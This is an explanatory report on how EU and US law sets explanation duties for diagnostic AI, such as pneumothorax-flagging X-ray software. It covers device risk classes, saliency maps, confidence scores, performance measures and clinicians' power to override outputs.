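# Explanation requirements for diagnostic AI: risk classes, saliency maps, confidence scores and the clinician's power to contest an output

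## What a diagnostic AI shows a clinician, and what contesting it means

Diagnostic AI is software that uses a trained model to detect a condition in a particular patient, diagnose it, or estimate the patient's risk of it. Most of it works on medical images. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorize such software before a company can sell it, and the agency keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorized. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorizations on that list up to June 2026, 76.2% of them in radiology. Annual authorizations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. These totals overstate the number of diagnostic tools, because new versions of one product appear as separate entries and about a quarter of the entries are scanners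 and similar machines, in which the AI typically does tasks such as reducing noise or reconstructing the image.

As diagnostic AI tools have spread, lawmakers, regulators and hospitals have begun to ask for explanations of why the software gave a particular result, in addition to evidence that it works well in general. Their reasoning is that a clinician who is responsible for a diagnosis needs some way to recognize a bad result and reject it. How much explanation the law requires depends partly on the device's risk class, which a regulator assigns based on the harm the device could do if it failed.

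### A flagged X-ray

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a model examines a frontal chest X-ray for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with air between the lung and the chest wall. The model's score is 0.80, above the threshold of 0.50, so the software flags the image. It also places a heatmap over the upper right chest. The radiologist looks at the same image and sees no collapse.

Real products come close to this. The FDA cleared one from GE HealthCare's Critical Care Suite on 25 May 2023. According to the filing, which Innolitics republishes, the software flags suspicious chest X-rays, marks the suspected area with an overlay and displays the algorithm's confidence as a graphic.

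*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review written for radiologists, describes how an image usually becomes a score such as 0.80. The software standardizes the pixel values and resizes the image to a fixed dimension. The model then puts those numbers through many layers of arithmetic to produce the score. Developers don't write a rule for what the edge of a collapsed lung looks like. They train the model beforehand, adjusting the arithmetic over thousands of example images until the scores match the labels. GE used more than 12,000 images from six sources.

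The flag is much cruder because the software only checks the score against the threshold. A score of 0.51 raises the same flag as 0.99. If the manufacturer had set the threshold at 0.85, this patient's flag would disappear, and so would the flags on some patients who really have a pneumothorax.

Three measures describe how well flags perform overall. The FDA's August 2023 clearance summary for qXR-PTX-PE, a Qure.ai product that also looks for pneumothorax, provides a real example. Qure.ai tested the product on 613 chest X-rays, and three experienced thoracic radiologists supplied the correct answers.

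| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flag | 190 | 15 |
| No flag | 11 | 397 |

Sensitivity is the share of X-rays with the condition that the software flags, here 190 of 201 (94.5%). Specificity is the share of X-rays without the condition that it does not flag, here 397 of 412 (96.4%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged X-rays that have the condition, here 190 of 205 (92.7%).

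A radiologist with a flag in front of her cares most about the predictive value, and unfortunately it doesn't travel. It depends on prevalence, meaning how common the condition is among the patients the software sees:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

A third of the X-rays in Qure.ai's test showed a pneumothorax (collapsed lung). If the figure at a hospital were 2%, and the software's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, then out of 10,000 X-rays it would flag 189 of the 200 that show the condition and about 357 of the 9,800 that don't. Only 35% of its flags would be right, so a radiologist there would often see no collapsed lung on a flagged image.

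The score of 0.80 differs from these measures. It means an 80% chance of pneumothorax only if the model is well calibrated, so that about 80% of the cases it scores at 0.80 turn out to have the condition.

### Information about the system, the reason and the doubt

People use "transparency" and "explainability" loosely, which matters when someone has to write a specification. It helps to distinguish information about the system as a whole, an explanation of one output (the result for one patient), and a statement of how uncertain that output is.

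Information about the system includes facts such as its training data and tested performance. Qure.ai discloses in its summary that 74% of the training images came from India and 3.9% from the United States. The summary of GE's filing lists the algorithm's sensitivity as 96.3% for large pneumothoraces and 75.0% for small ones. This information is useful, but it is the same for every patient. An explanation is specific to the patient and identifies what in this X-ray pushed the score to 0.80. Uncertainty, which is also specific to the patient, is how likely the output is to be wrong.

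*Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) similarly distinguishes between the AI's result for a patient, its confidence in that result, and the model's performance across a group. It adds that clinicians may not know whether a probability is high or low until they see how the model's predictions are spread across all patients. For example, a score of 0.80 may seem high until a clinician sees that half the day's X-rays scored above it.

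Performance figures, confidence scores and explanations can't replace one another, and pneumothorax is the standard example. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* reports that pneumothorax models have relied on chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. A drain on the image is a very good sign that the patient has, or had, a collapsed lung, but it doesn't help the model detect one in a patient who hasn't been treated. Such a model can have excellent overall performance figures and give a high confidence score to an image of a drained lung. A radiologist could learn that the model was relying on the drain from an explanation that pointed to it, but not from either number.

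*Evaluating Explainability*, a January 2026 framework from FDA scientists, lists confidence ratings as a form of explainability, alongside heatmaps and example cases. That grouping is unhelpful for a buyer, because a vendor could answer a demand for "explainability" by displaying a confidence score of 0.80 without giving the radiologist any reason for the output.

The heatmap comes closer to being an explanation. A heatmap, or saliency map, marks the regions that some method estimates raised the model's score, but the radiologist has to work out why those regions mattered. The map may also be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect what actually determined the score, even if it looks sensible. *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a November 2026 interview study on chest X-ray software, nevertheless found that radiologists considered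 the heatmap and the confidence level the most essential features. One said the map boosted confidence "because I can see what it saw", though a map can't guarantee that. Another wanted the software to explain how it reached its answer.

GE's overlay touched at least part of 98.1% of the pneumothoraces in its test and agreed fully on the affected regions in 67.8%. Those figures come from X-rays that showed a pneumothorax. If the flag in the invented case is false, there is no true area for the heatmap to match, so the figures can't be used to predict where it will appear.

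### Noticing, giving a reason, getting the output set aside

A clinician can contest an output only if they notice that it may be wrong, can give a reason, and have both the authority and a practical way to get it set aside or reviewed.

The radiologist in the pneumothorax case noticed that she disagreed with the flag because she looked at the image herself, but she may be the one who is mistaken. In GE's reader study, clinicians judged the same kind of images with and without the software. Unaided, they caught only 67.4% of pneumothoraces and correctly cleared 76.6% of the images that had none. The readers included emergency doctors, internists and nurse practitioners, so a radiologist probably does better than average. Still, her disagreement with the flag shows only that either she or the software is wrong.

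Clinicians have a harder time noticing an error when the software flags nothing. If it misses a pneumothorax, there is no score or saliency map to contest, and with a product like Qure.ai's the X-ray stays in the routine queue. Del Gaizo (2026) surveyed radiologists at a national teleradiology service who used an FDA-cleared detector of bleeding in the brain. A minority reported looking less carefully after a negative result. Such self-reports probably understate the habit, which later experiments measure more directly.

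When an experienced radiologist contests a finding, "I don't see it" may be reason enough. A reason that identifies what misled the model is more useful, because a colleague can check it and the manufacturer can fix the problem. In GE's account of its algorithm's development, for example, an early version mistook the space between the patient's arms and body for a collapsed lung. Respondents to the teleradiology survey blamed artifacts and calcifications for false alarms on brain scans.

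In the pneumothorax case the heatmap gives the radiologist a place to look for one. Say she finds a skin fold in the upper right chest, which can imitate the edge of a collapsed lung. That is a candidate reason, and a decent one, though the map alone can't establish that the fold is what raised the score. (Whether she needs the model's reasons at all, or only good evidence of her own, is a matter of philosophical dispute.)

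Formally, she has the authority to overrule the flag and report a normal chest. GE's indications for use rule out relying solely on the software to make or confirm a diagnosis, and they state that it does not replace a qualified physician's review. It is less certain whether she can mark the flag as wrong in practice, whether her rejection is recorded, and whether anyone at the hospital or the manufacturer reviews it. *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology* (2026), a review of AI in cancer surgery, calls for audit logs that record the software version, defined oversight and incident review. It argues that an error can start in the model, the local installation, a change in the data or with the user, so responsibility may be spread across several parties. Without such a log, nobody could later establish which version of the model had scored this X-ray at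 0.80.

Clinicians may also be afraid to contest an output. The teleradiologists raised medicolegal concerns, understandably, since a radiologist who wrongly overrules a flag leaves a written record of having done so.

Patients and hospitals can also contest outputs. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes a patient who asks why the computer thinks she has cancer, and a radiologist who has an 87% score and a heatmap but can't tell her. A hospital can complain to the manufacturer or stop using the product. This section focuses on clinicians because they are usually the only people who see the output in time to keep it from affecting treatment.

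### What products on the market display

Many products would show the radiologist less than the one in the pneumothorax case. *The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024) reviewed the FDA's public summaries for AI that helps interpret medical images and found 140 clearances between January 2016 and October 2023, covering 104 products. Triage products, which flag cases so that a clinician reads them sooner, made up 59%. Another 19% were detection products, which mark suspicious spots on the image. The rest offered a diagnosis, with or without marks, and for one application the software interpreted the image with no clinician reviewing it, so nobody was in a position to notice an error.

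The most common output by far was binary (suspicious or not). Among products that gave more detail, numerical scores outnumbered categories such as "low", "medium" and "high" by about three to one.

At least 59% of the products, about 61 of the 104, offered no explanation, because triage products don't mark the image or explain the flag in any other way. Among the others, the most common explanation by far was showing the location of the finding. Five products described the finding in words (calling a lesion "round", for example), five gave measurements, and one displayed similar cases from its training data. None offered a counterfactual, an altered image that shows what would have to change for the prediction to flip.

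Even this count is generous, because McNamara and colleagues treated a box around a lesion as an explanation, whereas for a detection product the box is arguably just the finding. If location is excluded, at most 11 of the 104 products offered any explanation.

What a product shows the clinician depends more on its intended use than on the disease. Qure.ai and GE both have products that look for pneumothorax on chest X-rays, and both products were cleared in 2023. GE's shows a flag, an overlay and a confidence display. Qure.ai's is for triage only and doesn't mark the original image, so a radiologist who disagreed with it would have only the flag to contest.

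The broadest survey of the years since is *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026), which examined 519 FDA summaries from 2021 to 2025. It found that 18 (3.5%) disclosed any explainability method, mostly generic visualizations, saliency maps or highlighted regions. The share never exceeded 5.5% in any year. The survey's coding guide defined explainability broadly enough to include confidence scores.

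That 3.5% is almost certainly too low as a measure of what clinicians see. Salih and colleagues recorded no explainability evidence for 2023, yet the public summary of GE's product, cleared that May, describes both an overlay and a confidence display. Either their keyword search missed that summary or their reviewers didn't count such features. The 3.5% also excludes 586 of the 1,105 summaries, which they had dropped for containing no relevant evidence. If none of those described a method, the share falls to 1.6%. The survey is better evidence of what the summaries report than of what the products display. A hospital that wants to know what a product displays will mostly have to ask the vendor for a demonstration.

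*The Missing Link*, a December 2025 study, examined the screens of only 17 radiology products, all with FDA or European certification. The screens typically combined a category, a number and a visual element, which is roughly what the radiologist in the pneumothorax case sees. They rarely showed the reasoning behind the output. Clinicians' control over the software ranged from starting the analysis in a single step to working through several stages, and few products let them go back to an output to question or correct it.

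## Finding the risk class and the explanation duties in Europe

In the European Union, a diagnostic tool's explanation duties depend on its risk class. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) determines the class, and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes duties on every AI tool above the lowest one. Those duties apply to medical devices from August 2028, although a reform now before the European Parliament could remove most of them before then.

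### The international grid

European practice borrows from a grid published in 2014 by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators. One axis of the grid is the seriousness of the patient's situation, and the other is the role of the software's output in the clinical decision.

| Patient's situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
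| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV is the highest. A situation is critical if accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. It is serious if accuracy is important to avoid an unnecessary intervention, such as a biopsy, or if timely treatment is important to limit irreversible harm. Other situations are non-serious.

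The roles are harder to tell apart. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a position paper from the trade association for makers of imaging equipment, reproduces two of the IMDRF's definitions. An output informs if it won't trigger immediate or near-term action, as with a list of treatment options. It drives if it guides the next test or treatment, which includes triage, detecting early signs of disease and helping a clinician make a definitive diagnosis. An output treats or diagnoses if someone will act on it at once or soon, for example because the software itself detects the disease.

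A pneumothorax can kill quickly if trapped air compresses the heart, so the situation is critical. A flag that moves the X-ray up a radiologist's list is triage, which puts the software in category III. The software would move to category IV if the manufacturer claimed that it diagnosed pneumothorax by itself.

In 2025 the IMDRF published another document, N81, which offers considerations for describing software risk rather than a new table of categories. According to COCIR, N81 puts less weight on whether software informs or drives clinical management, and more on how much practical control and oversight people have over it.

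### Rule 11 and the pneumothorax flag

The MDR has four classes. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would amend the MDR, describes them as low risk (class I), low to medium (IIa), medium to high (IIb) and high (III). Laboratory tests have their own regulation, the IVDR, with classes A to D. (The United States also has its own classes, which don't correspond to either set.)

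Rule 11 of the MDR puts software in class IIa if it provides information that clinicians use for diagnostic or treatment decisions. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious decline in health or a surgical intervention, and to III if they could cause death or an irreversible decline in health. Software that monitors physiological processes is also in IIa, or in IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

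Read literally, Rule 11 puts the pneumothorax flag in class III, because the patient could die if the software fails to flag an X-ray and the radiologist gets to it hours later. But almost any diagnostic decision could contribute to a death, so a literal reading would put a lot of software in class III.

The Medical Device Coordination Group, in which national authorities agree on how to apply the MDR, avoids this in its guidance by assigning a class to each cell of the IMDRF grid. In a critical situation, software that diagnoses is in class III, software that drives clinical management is in IIb and software that informs it is in IIa. In a serious situation the classes are IIb, IIa and IIa, and in a non-serious one they are all IIa. On this reading the pneumothorax flag belongs in class IIb, which is probably the better answer for a product whose intended use requires a radiologist to review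 every image.

The risk class depends heavily on how the manufacturer describes the product. If a manufacturer said that its model "informs" the radiologist, "prioritizes" X-rays or "detects" pneumothorax, the guidance would point to class IIa, IIb or III respectively. COCIR raises this problem about the proposed reform, noting that the manufacturer's stated purpose is decisive under the MDR and that manufacturers are free to write "inform" instead of "drive". A buyer should therefore compare the intended purpose in the instructions with the claims in the sales material.

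Very little diagnostic software can qualify for class I. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device manufacturers, lists a cardio training app that recommends workouts as one example of class I software, and calls another of its examples far-fetched. Buyers may still find older products with a lower class, because transitional rules let some devices certified under the previous law stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028.

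### Why classes IIa to III carry the same AI duties

A manufacturer can certify most class I software itself. For class IIa and above, an independent organization called a notified body must check the device and its documentation before it can go on sale.

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by a safety law listed in Annex I, and the product must need a third-party assessment under that law. The MDR is on the list, so diagnostic software in class IIa, IIb or III meets both conditions. *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a briefing by the law firm Taylor Wessing, concludes that the vast majority of AI-enabled devices are automatically high-risk and that only a narrow group of self-certified devices may be exempt.

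Whether the flag belongs in class IIa, IIb or III has long been argued over, but it makes no difference under the AI Act. The class affects oversight and evidence requirements, not what the radiologist sees on the screen. As COCIR explains, it determines how often the notified body samples the technical documentation and how often the manufacturer must report to the authorities, and class III devices generally need a clinical investigation.

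The Act allows some adjustment within the high-risk group, because Article 14 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A manufacturer of class III software could hardly defend using the same measures as the manufacturer of a low-stakes class IIa product, but the Act doesn't specify how the measures should differ.

### Interpreting and overriding an output

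Article 13 requires the provider, normally the manufacturer, to make the system transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger health. Where applicable, the instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

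The Act doesn't define "interpret", and the word has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, a radiologist can interpret a flag if she knows that the score passed a threshold, what the threshold is and how often flags are right. On the strong reading, she must also be able to find out why this X-ray scored 0.80.

The weak reading of Article 13 fits the text better. The phrase "where applicable" implies that some high-risk systems won't be able to explain their outputs, and the Act doesn't ban them. Lawmakers also used the word "explanations" in Article 86, which gives affected people a right, but chose "interpret" in Article 13. A triage product such as Qure.ai's, which leaves the original image unmarked, could plausibly comply if its instructions were good enough. Article 13 may therefore not guarantee buyers a reason for each output.

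Article 14 concerns human oversight. The provider must build or specify measures that enable the people overseeing the system, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and detect anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available
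- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.

The last item gives the radiologist in the pneumothorax case what she needs to reject the flag, and the others help her much less. A manufacturer could arguably deal with automation bias through a paragraph in the instructions and a slide in the training course, but neither would show that radiologists catch false flags. Article 14 sets no maximum rate of over-reliance and doesn't require a reader study in which the software is wrong.

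The Act sets no standard for interpretation tools. A saliency map seems to count as one, but the Act contains no test of whether a map is faithful to the model. One could reasonably argue that nobody can interpret an output "correctly" with an unfaithful map, though a manufacturer would have some room to dispute this. The Act requires providers to declare accuracy figures but does not specifically require calibrated confidence scores. Harmonised standards, the technical documents that manufacturers can follow to show compliance, may eventually fill some of these gaps. Taylor Wessing reports that the necessary standards are not yet in place, which is one reason lawmakers postponed the duties.

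Under Article 26, a hospital that deploys the system must use it according to the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep the automatically generated logs that it controls for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

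The words "authority" and "support" are useful to clinicians because a radiologist who needs a manager's permission to overrule a flag arguably lacks both. But Article 26 doesn't set a minimum time for her to review each image or require the hospital to record her disagreement. It also doesn't require anyone to review an individual rejected flag unless the case suggests a wider risk or amounts to a serious incident. So the Act lets her set an output aside but leaves most of the follow-up to the hospital.

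### Rights that belong to the patient

Unlike these articles, Article 86 gives people a right to demand an explanation, but its scope is easy to overestimate. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces the wording. The right belongs to a person affected by a decision that a deployer took based on output from "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III". The decision must have legal effects or similarly significant ones, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

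Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, but not diagnosis. Its main medical entry covers systems for triaging emergency patients, prioritizing emergency calls and dispatching ambulances. Another entry covers public authorities' decisions about eligibility for healthcare services. Pneumothorax software is normally high-risk because of Annex I, the list of product safety laws. Article 86 applies only to Annex III systems, so it gives no right to a patient with a wrong flag. The 2026 amendments to the Act kept this limit. The European Commission's *Article 86*, a page showing the law as of 27 July 2026, still describes the right as covering systems in Annex III.

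Some products are close to being emergency triage systems. Software that reorders a radiologist's worklist changes which images the radiologist reads first, not which emergency patients a doctor sees first. But if an emergency department used chest X-ray flags to decide the order in which it treated patients, a patient could argue that the software had become an emergency triage system. The manufacturer's intended purpose would again matter.

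Even where Article 86 applies, the hospital only has to explain the AI system's role in the process and the main elements of the decision. It could do this by saying that the software gave the patient a low priority and that a nurse accepted it, without explaining why the model produced a low score. Under Article 26, deployers must tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, but this duty, too, covers only systems listed in Annex III. The AI Act therefore doesn't require a hospital to tell a patient that diagnostic software has examined her X-ray if the software is high-risk only under Annex I.

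Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, reads this as referring to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose right to an explanation takes precedence.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are narrower for health data, where the patient must have given explicit consent or the processing must be necessary for a substantial public interest recognized in law. When an organization relies on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

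The EU's Court of Justice explained what the GDPR means by "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so an algorithm or a description of every processing step would not be enough. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be adequate. If the company claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to give it to the authority or court, which would weigh the competing interests.

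The Court reasoned that people can't effectively challenge an automated decision if they don't understand how it came about. The example of changed data is a counterfactual explanation, which none of the products in McNamara and colleagues' review offered. This kind of explanation would be harder to provide for an X-ray than for a credit score. A customer can understand that a higher income would have changed the outcome, but telling a patient that different pixel values would have lowered the score is useless unless someone can translate those values into anatomy.

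In most diagnostic work the ruling won't apply, because a clinician makes the decision. A radiologist who examines the image and overrules the software's flag has clearly not made a solely automated decision. The answer is less clear if a clinician accepts every flag without looking. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A patient could try the same argument against a hospital whose staff routinely approve the software's output, and it would be stronger against software that reports scans as normal with no clinician involved.

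These are all patients' rights. A radiologist can't use Article 15 of the GDPR to make a manufacturer explain a score, although her hospital may need the manufacturer's help to answer a patient. For consumers generally, the European consumer organization BEUC wants official guidelines to require deployers to offer explanations proactively, with a right to complain if they don't (*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026).

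### What applies now

In the summer of 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. For medical devices they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

Articles 13, 14 and 26 therefore don't yet bind the maker of pneumothorax software or the hospital using it. Even in August 2028 they won't apply to every product, because the AI Act largely exempts systems already on the market before its high-risk rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. A hospital that wants these protections for an existing tool will have to get them by contract.

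Providers and deployers already have a general duty to take measures to support AI literacy among their staff. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes this as softer than the earlier duty to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. It is less clear whether the right to an explanation in Article 86 applies yet. The law firm notes that the postponement is limited to Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on its face the right has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rules that make an Annex III system high-risk are in Chapter III, and a hospital could argue that nobody can use the right until those rules apply.

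The Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety component", so AI that only assists users or improves performance doesn't become high-risk just because it is inside a regulated product, if its failure wouldn't endanger anyone. This may help the maker of a scanner with a convenience feature, but it does little for the maker of standalone diagnostic software, because that software is itself the regulated product.

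During the negotiations, Parliament had also wanted to make a much larger change by moving medical devices from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Products under the laws in Section A carry the full high-risk duties, while those in Section B, which includes cars and aircraft, are exempt from nearly all of them. Health Action International, a campaign group, objected in its briefing *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that devices would keep the "high-risk" label without meaningful high-risk duties. The final agreement of 7 May 2026 kept devices in Section A, although it moved machinery out.

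The agreement also lets the Commission limit AI Act requirements where device law has equivalent ones. White & Case says the Commission would do this through delegated acts, which Parliament can block. Gleiss Lutz's *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*, another law firm's briefing, refers to implementing acts, which Parliament cannot block. Either way, the Commission would need to show equivalence. That looks difficult for Articles 13 and 14, since the MDR requires clear instructions and protection against user error but has no specific rule on automation bias or on overriding an AI output.

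### The device reform before Parliament

The move to Section B is still possible through the Commission's separate reform of device law, which it proposed on 16 December 2025. *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, traces the reform to an evaluation that found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks in the current system.

If the reform passed as proposed, Articles 13, 14 and 26 of the AI Act would no longer apply directly to medical devices. The European Commission could add AI requirements to device law "where needed", taking into account Chapter III, Section 2, of the Act. That section contains Articles 13 and 14, so versions of both could return. Article 26 is in Section 3, so the Commission would not have to take it into account under the proposal. That article requires hospitals to assign oversight to trained people with the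 authority to act, and it may be the most valuable of the three for clinicians.

MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the industry's case for the move. The trade association argues that makers of pathology software for cancer detection must already demonstrate clinical validity, monitor the product after sale and manage safety throughout its life, and that a separate conformity pathway for the AI would repeat that work without adding any meaningful check for patients. It makes the same argument about AI-enabled glucose monitors, where the risk to the patient is inseparable from the device.

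This argument is fair for performance evidence, since nobody benefits from proving the same sensitivity figure twice. It is weaker for explanation, because a product can have excellent clinical evidence and still not help a radiologist recognize a wrong output. Article 43 of the AI Act also adds the Act's requirements for Section A devices to the existing assessment under device law instead of creating a wholly separate pathway, although the manufacturer still has to produce the extra documentation.

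The reform would also rewrite Rule 11. According to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, a Commission official said the aim was to match software classes more closely to clinical risk and avoid putting software in too high a class. Software would start in Class I and move to IIa, IIb or III depending on how serious the situation was and whether the output informed or drove clinical management.

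Critics doubt that this would work. Gleiss Lutz notes that the new wording puts software in class IIa merely because it is used in a "non-serious situation", which could leave hardly anything in class I. COCIR adds that the clauses overlap and the highest matching class prevails. It also finds the phrase "risk of causing" death unclear, because the risk could come from the output, the disease or the surrounding situation.

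COCIR's alternative would replace "inform" and "drive" with a test of whether a healthcare professional oversees the output. The table shows which risk class the pneumothorax flag would fall into under each version when a radiologist reviews every image.

| Version of Rule 11 | Class of the flag |
| --- | --- |
| Current wording, read literally | III |
| Current wording, read with the official guidance | IIb |
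| Commission's proposal | IIb, or III if the highest matching clause prevails |
| COCIR's proposal | IIa |

COCIR argues that authorities can check oversight by asking practical questions, such as whether the professional sees the output before anyone acts on it and can reject it. That is a better test than the manufacturer's choice of verb. But the test would lower a product's class on the assumption that clinicians catch its errors, which needs evidence from tests that show clinicians wrong outputs. COCIR's version would also put all software for non-serious conditions in class I, even if no professional reviewed the output. Such software would no longer need a notified body, so it would fall outside the AI Act's high-risk duties even if devices stayed in Section A.

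Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026, and the Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reported that it had settled its position. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organizations, said the same day that the committee had missed a chance to improve patient safety. It warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Some of its members earn money from such checks, and MedTech Europe's members pay for them. The complaint suggests that the committee kept at least part of the AI Act exemption, but it doesn't show on what terms or what happened to Rule 11.

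The full Parliament has not yet voted. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the vote would take place in December. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must then agree on a final text. Until they do, devices remain in Section A, and manufacturers have to plan for Articles 13 and 14 to apply from August 2028.

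## Finding the risk class and the explanation duties in the United States

In the United States, explanation comes up before risk class, because some software is exempt from device regulation if it lets clinicians check the basis of its recommendations. Software that analyzes medical images can't qualify for this exemption. Once it is regulated as a device, federal rules require far more evidence of its performance than explanation of its individual outputs.

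### Four criteria for escaping regulation

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The Act added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the main federal law on medical devices. Under that section, decision-support software is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an ECG machine.
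2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes enabling that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

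The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads these criteria. The agency issued this guidance on 6 January and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. The guidance isn't legally binding, but it indicates which products the agency intends to pursue.

Under Criterion 1, software that analyzes a medical image is a device. The pneumothorax software analyzes X-rays, so it is a device no matter what it shows the radiologist. A radiologist's written report counts as medical information, so the FDA doesn't intend to regulate software that turns her written findings into a draft report with a diagnostic recommendation, provided it meets the other criteria. If the same software also analyzed the image to produce the findings, it would be a device.

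### What a developer must show under Criterion 4

To meet Criterion 4, the FDA recommends that a developer provide:

- the product's purpose, intended users and intended patients
- the inputs, with plain-language instructions on how to obtain them, why they are relevant and what quality they need
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies
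- in the output, relevant information about the individual patient and any known problems, such as missing or corrupted data.

Most of this information describes the system as a whole. Two of the FDA's examples show how much information it expects for the individual patient.

One product applies practice guidelines to list treatment options for end-stage kidney disease. It passes because the clinician can see which guidelines it applies, how the patient's details match the criteria for each option, and whether any expected information is missing from the record.

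Another product uses the medical record, including the latest mammography report, to list follow-up options after a patient's annual mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and discloses its purpose, users, outputs and overall performance. The FDA still treats it as a device because the clinician can't tell what information it considers, whether the developer kept the training and test data independent, or what "the key variables that influenced the recommendations" were.

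A list of key variables comes close to explaining an individual output, and it goes further than the weak reading of Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires. But the FDA doesn't set a test for whether the listed variables determined the recommendation, so a developer could offer a post hoc list that isn't faithful to the model.

Software that applies guidelines can show which rules it used, but a neural network has no such rules to show. The FDA makes no exception for complex or proprietary software. The law firm Covington notes that the FDA's guidance doesn't address how AI products could meet the criteria, although the agency announced it as a document about AI.

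The agency has also relaxed its expectations somewhat. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, device lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) describe the disclosure expectations in the previous (2022) guidance as virtually impossible to meet. The new version accepts a summary of the general approach and tells developers to avoid overloading clinicians with information. The lawyers welcome this for companies with complex algorithms or trade secrets. A shorter account is easier for clinicians to use but may omit the detail that would have exposed a mistake.

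Criterion 4 gives developers of record-based software a commercial reason to explain its recommendations, because doing so can spare them FDA review. The maker of pneumothorax software doesn't get this benefit. As a result, the FDA's fullest requests for explanation concern products it doesn't review before sale. A developer that believes its product meets the criteria can start selling it without review. The developer of the mammography product could instead withhold its key variables and seek FDA authorization.

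### A cardiovascular risk, with and without a deadline

The FDA uses two nearly identical products to show how a prediction's time frame affects whether it regulates a product. One estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone the heart releases under strain. The FDA doesn't intend to regulate it. The other uses the same data to predict an event in the next 24 hours, and the FDA regulates it as a device.

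Both products could give the same explanation, but they differ in how much opportunity the clinician has to use it. In the FDA's view, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can't meet Criterion 4, because the clinician probably won't have time to review the basis of the recommendation, and urgency makes automation bias worse. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a device for the same reason, even if it uses only data from the medical record.

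In effect, the FDA relies on the clinician to catch errors when she has time, and on its own review of the evidence when she doesn't. This division is reasonable, but the boundary is vague. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that developers can't tell what prediction period would be long enough. Another of the FDA's examples, an estimate of death within 90 days of a lung transplant, is unregulated, though clinicians use it to plan before the operation.

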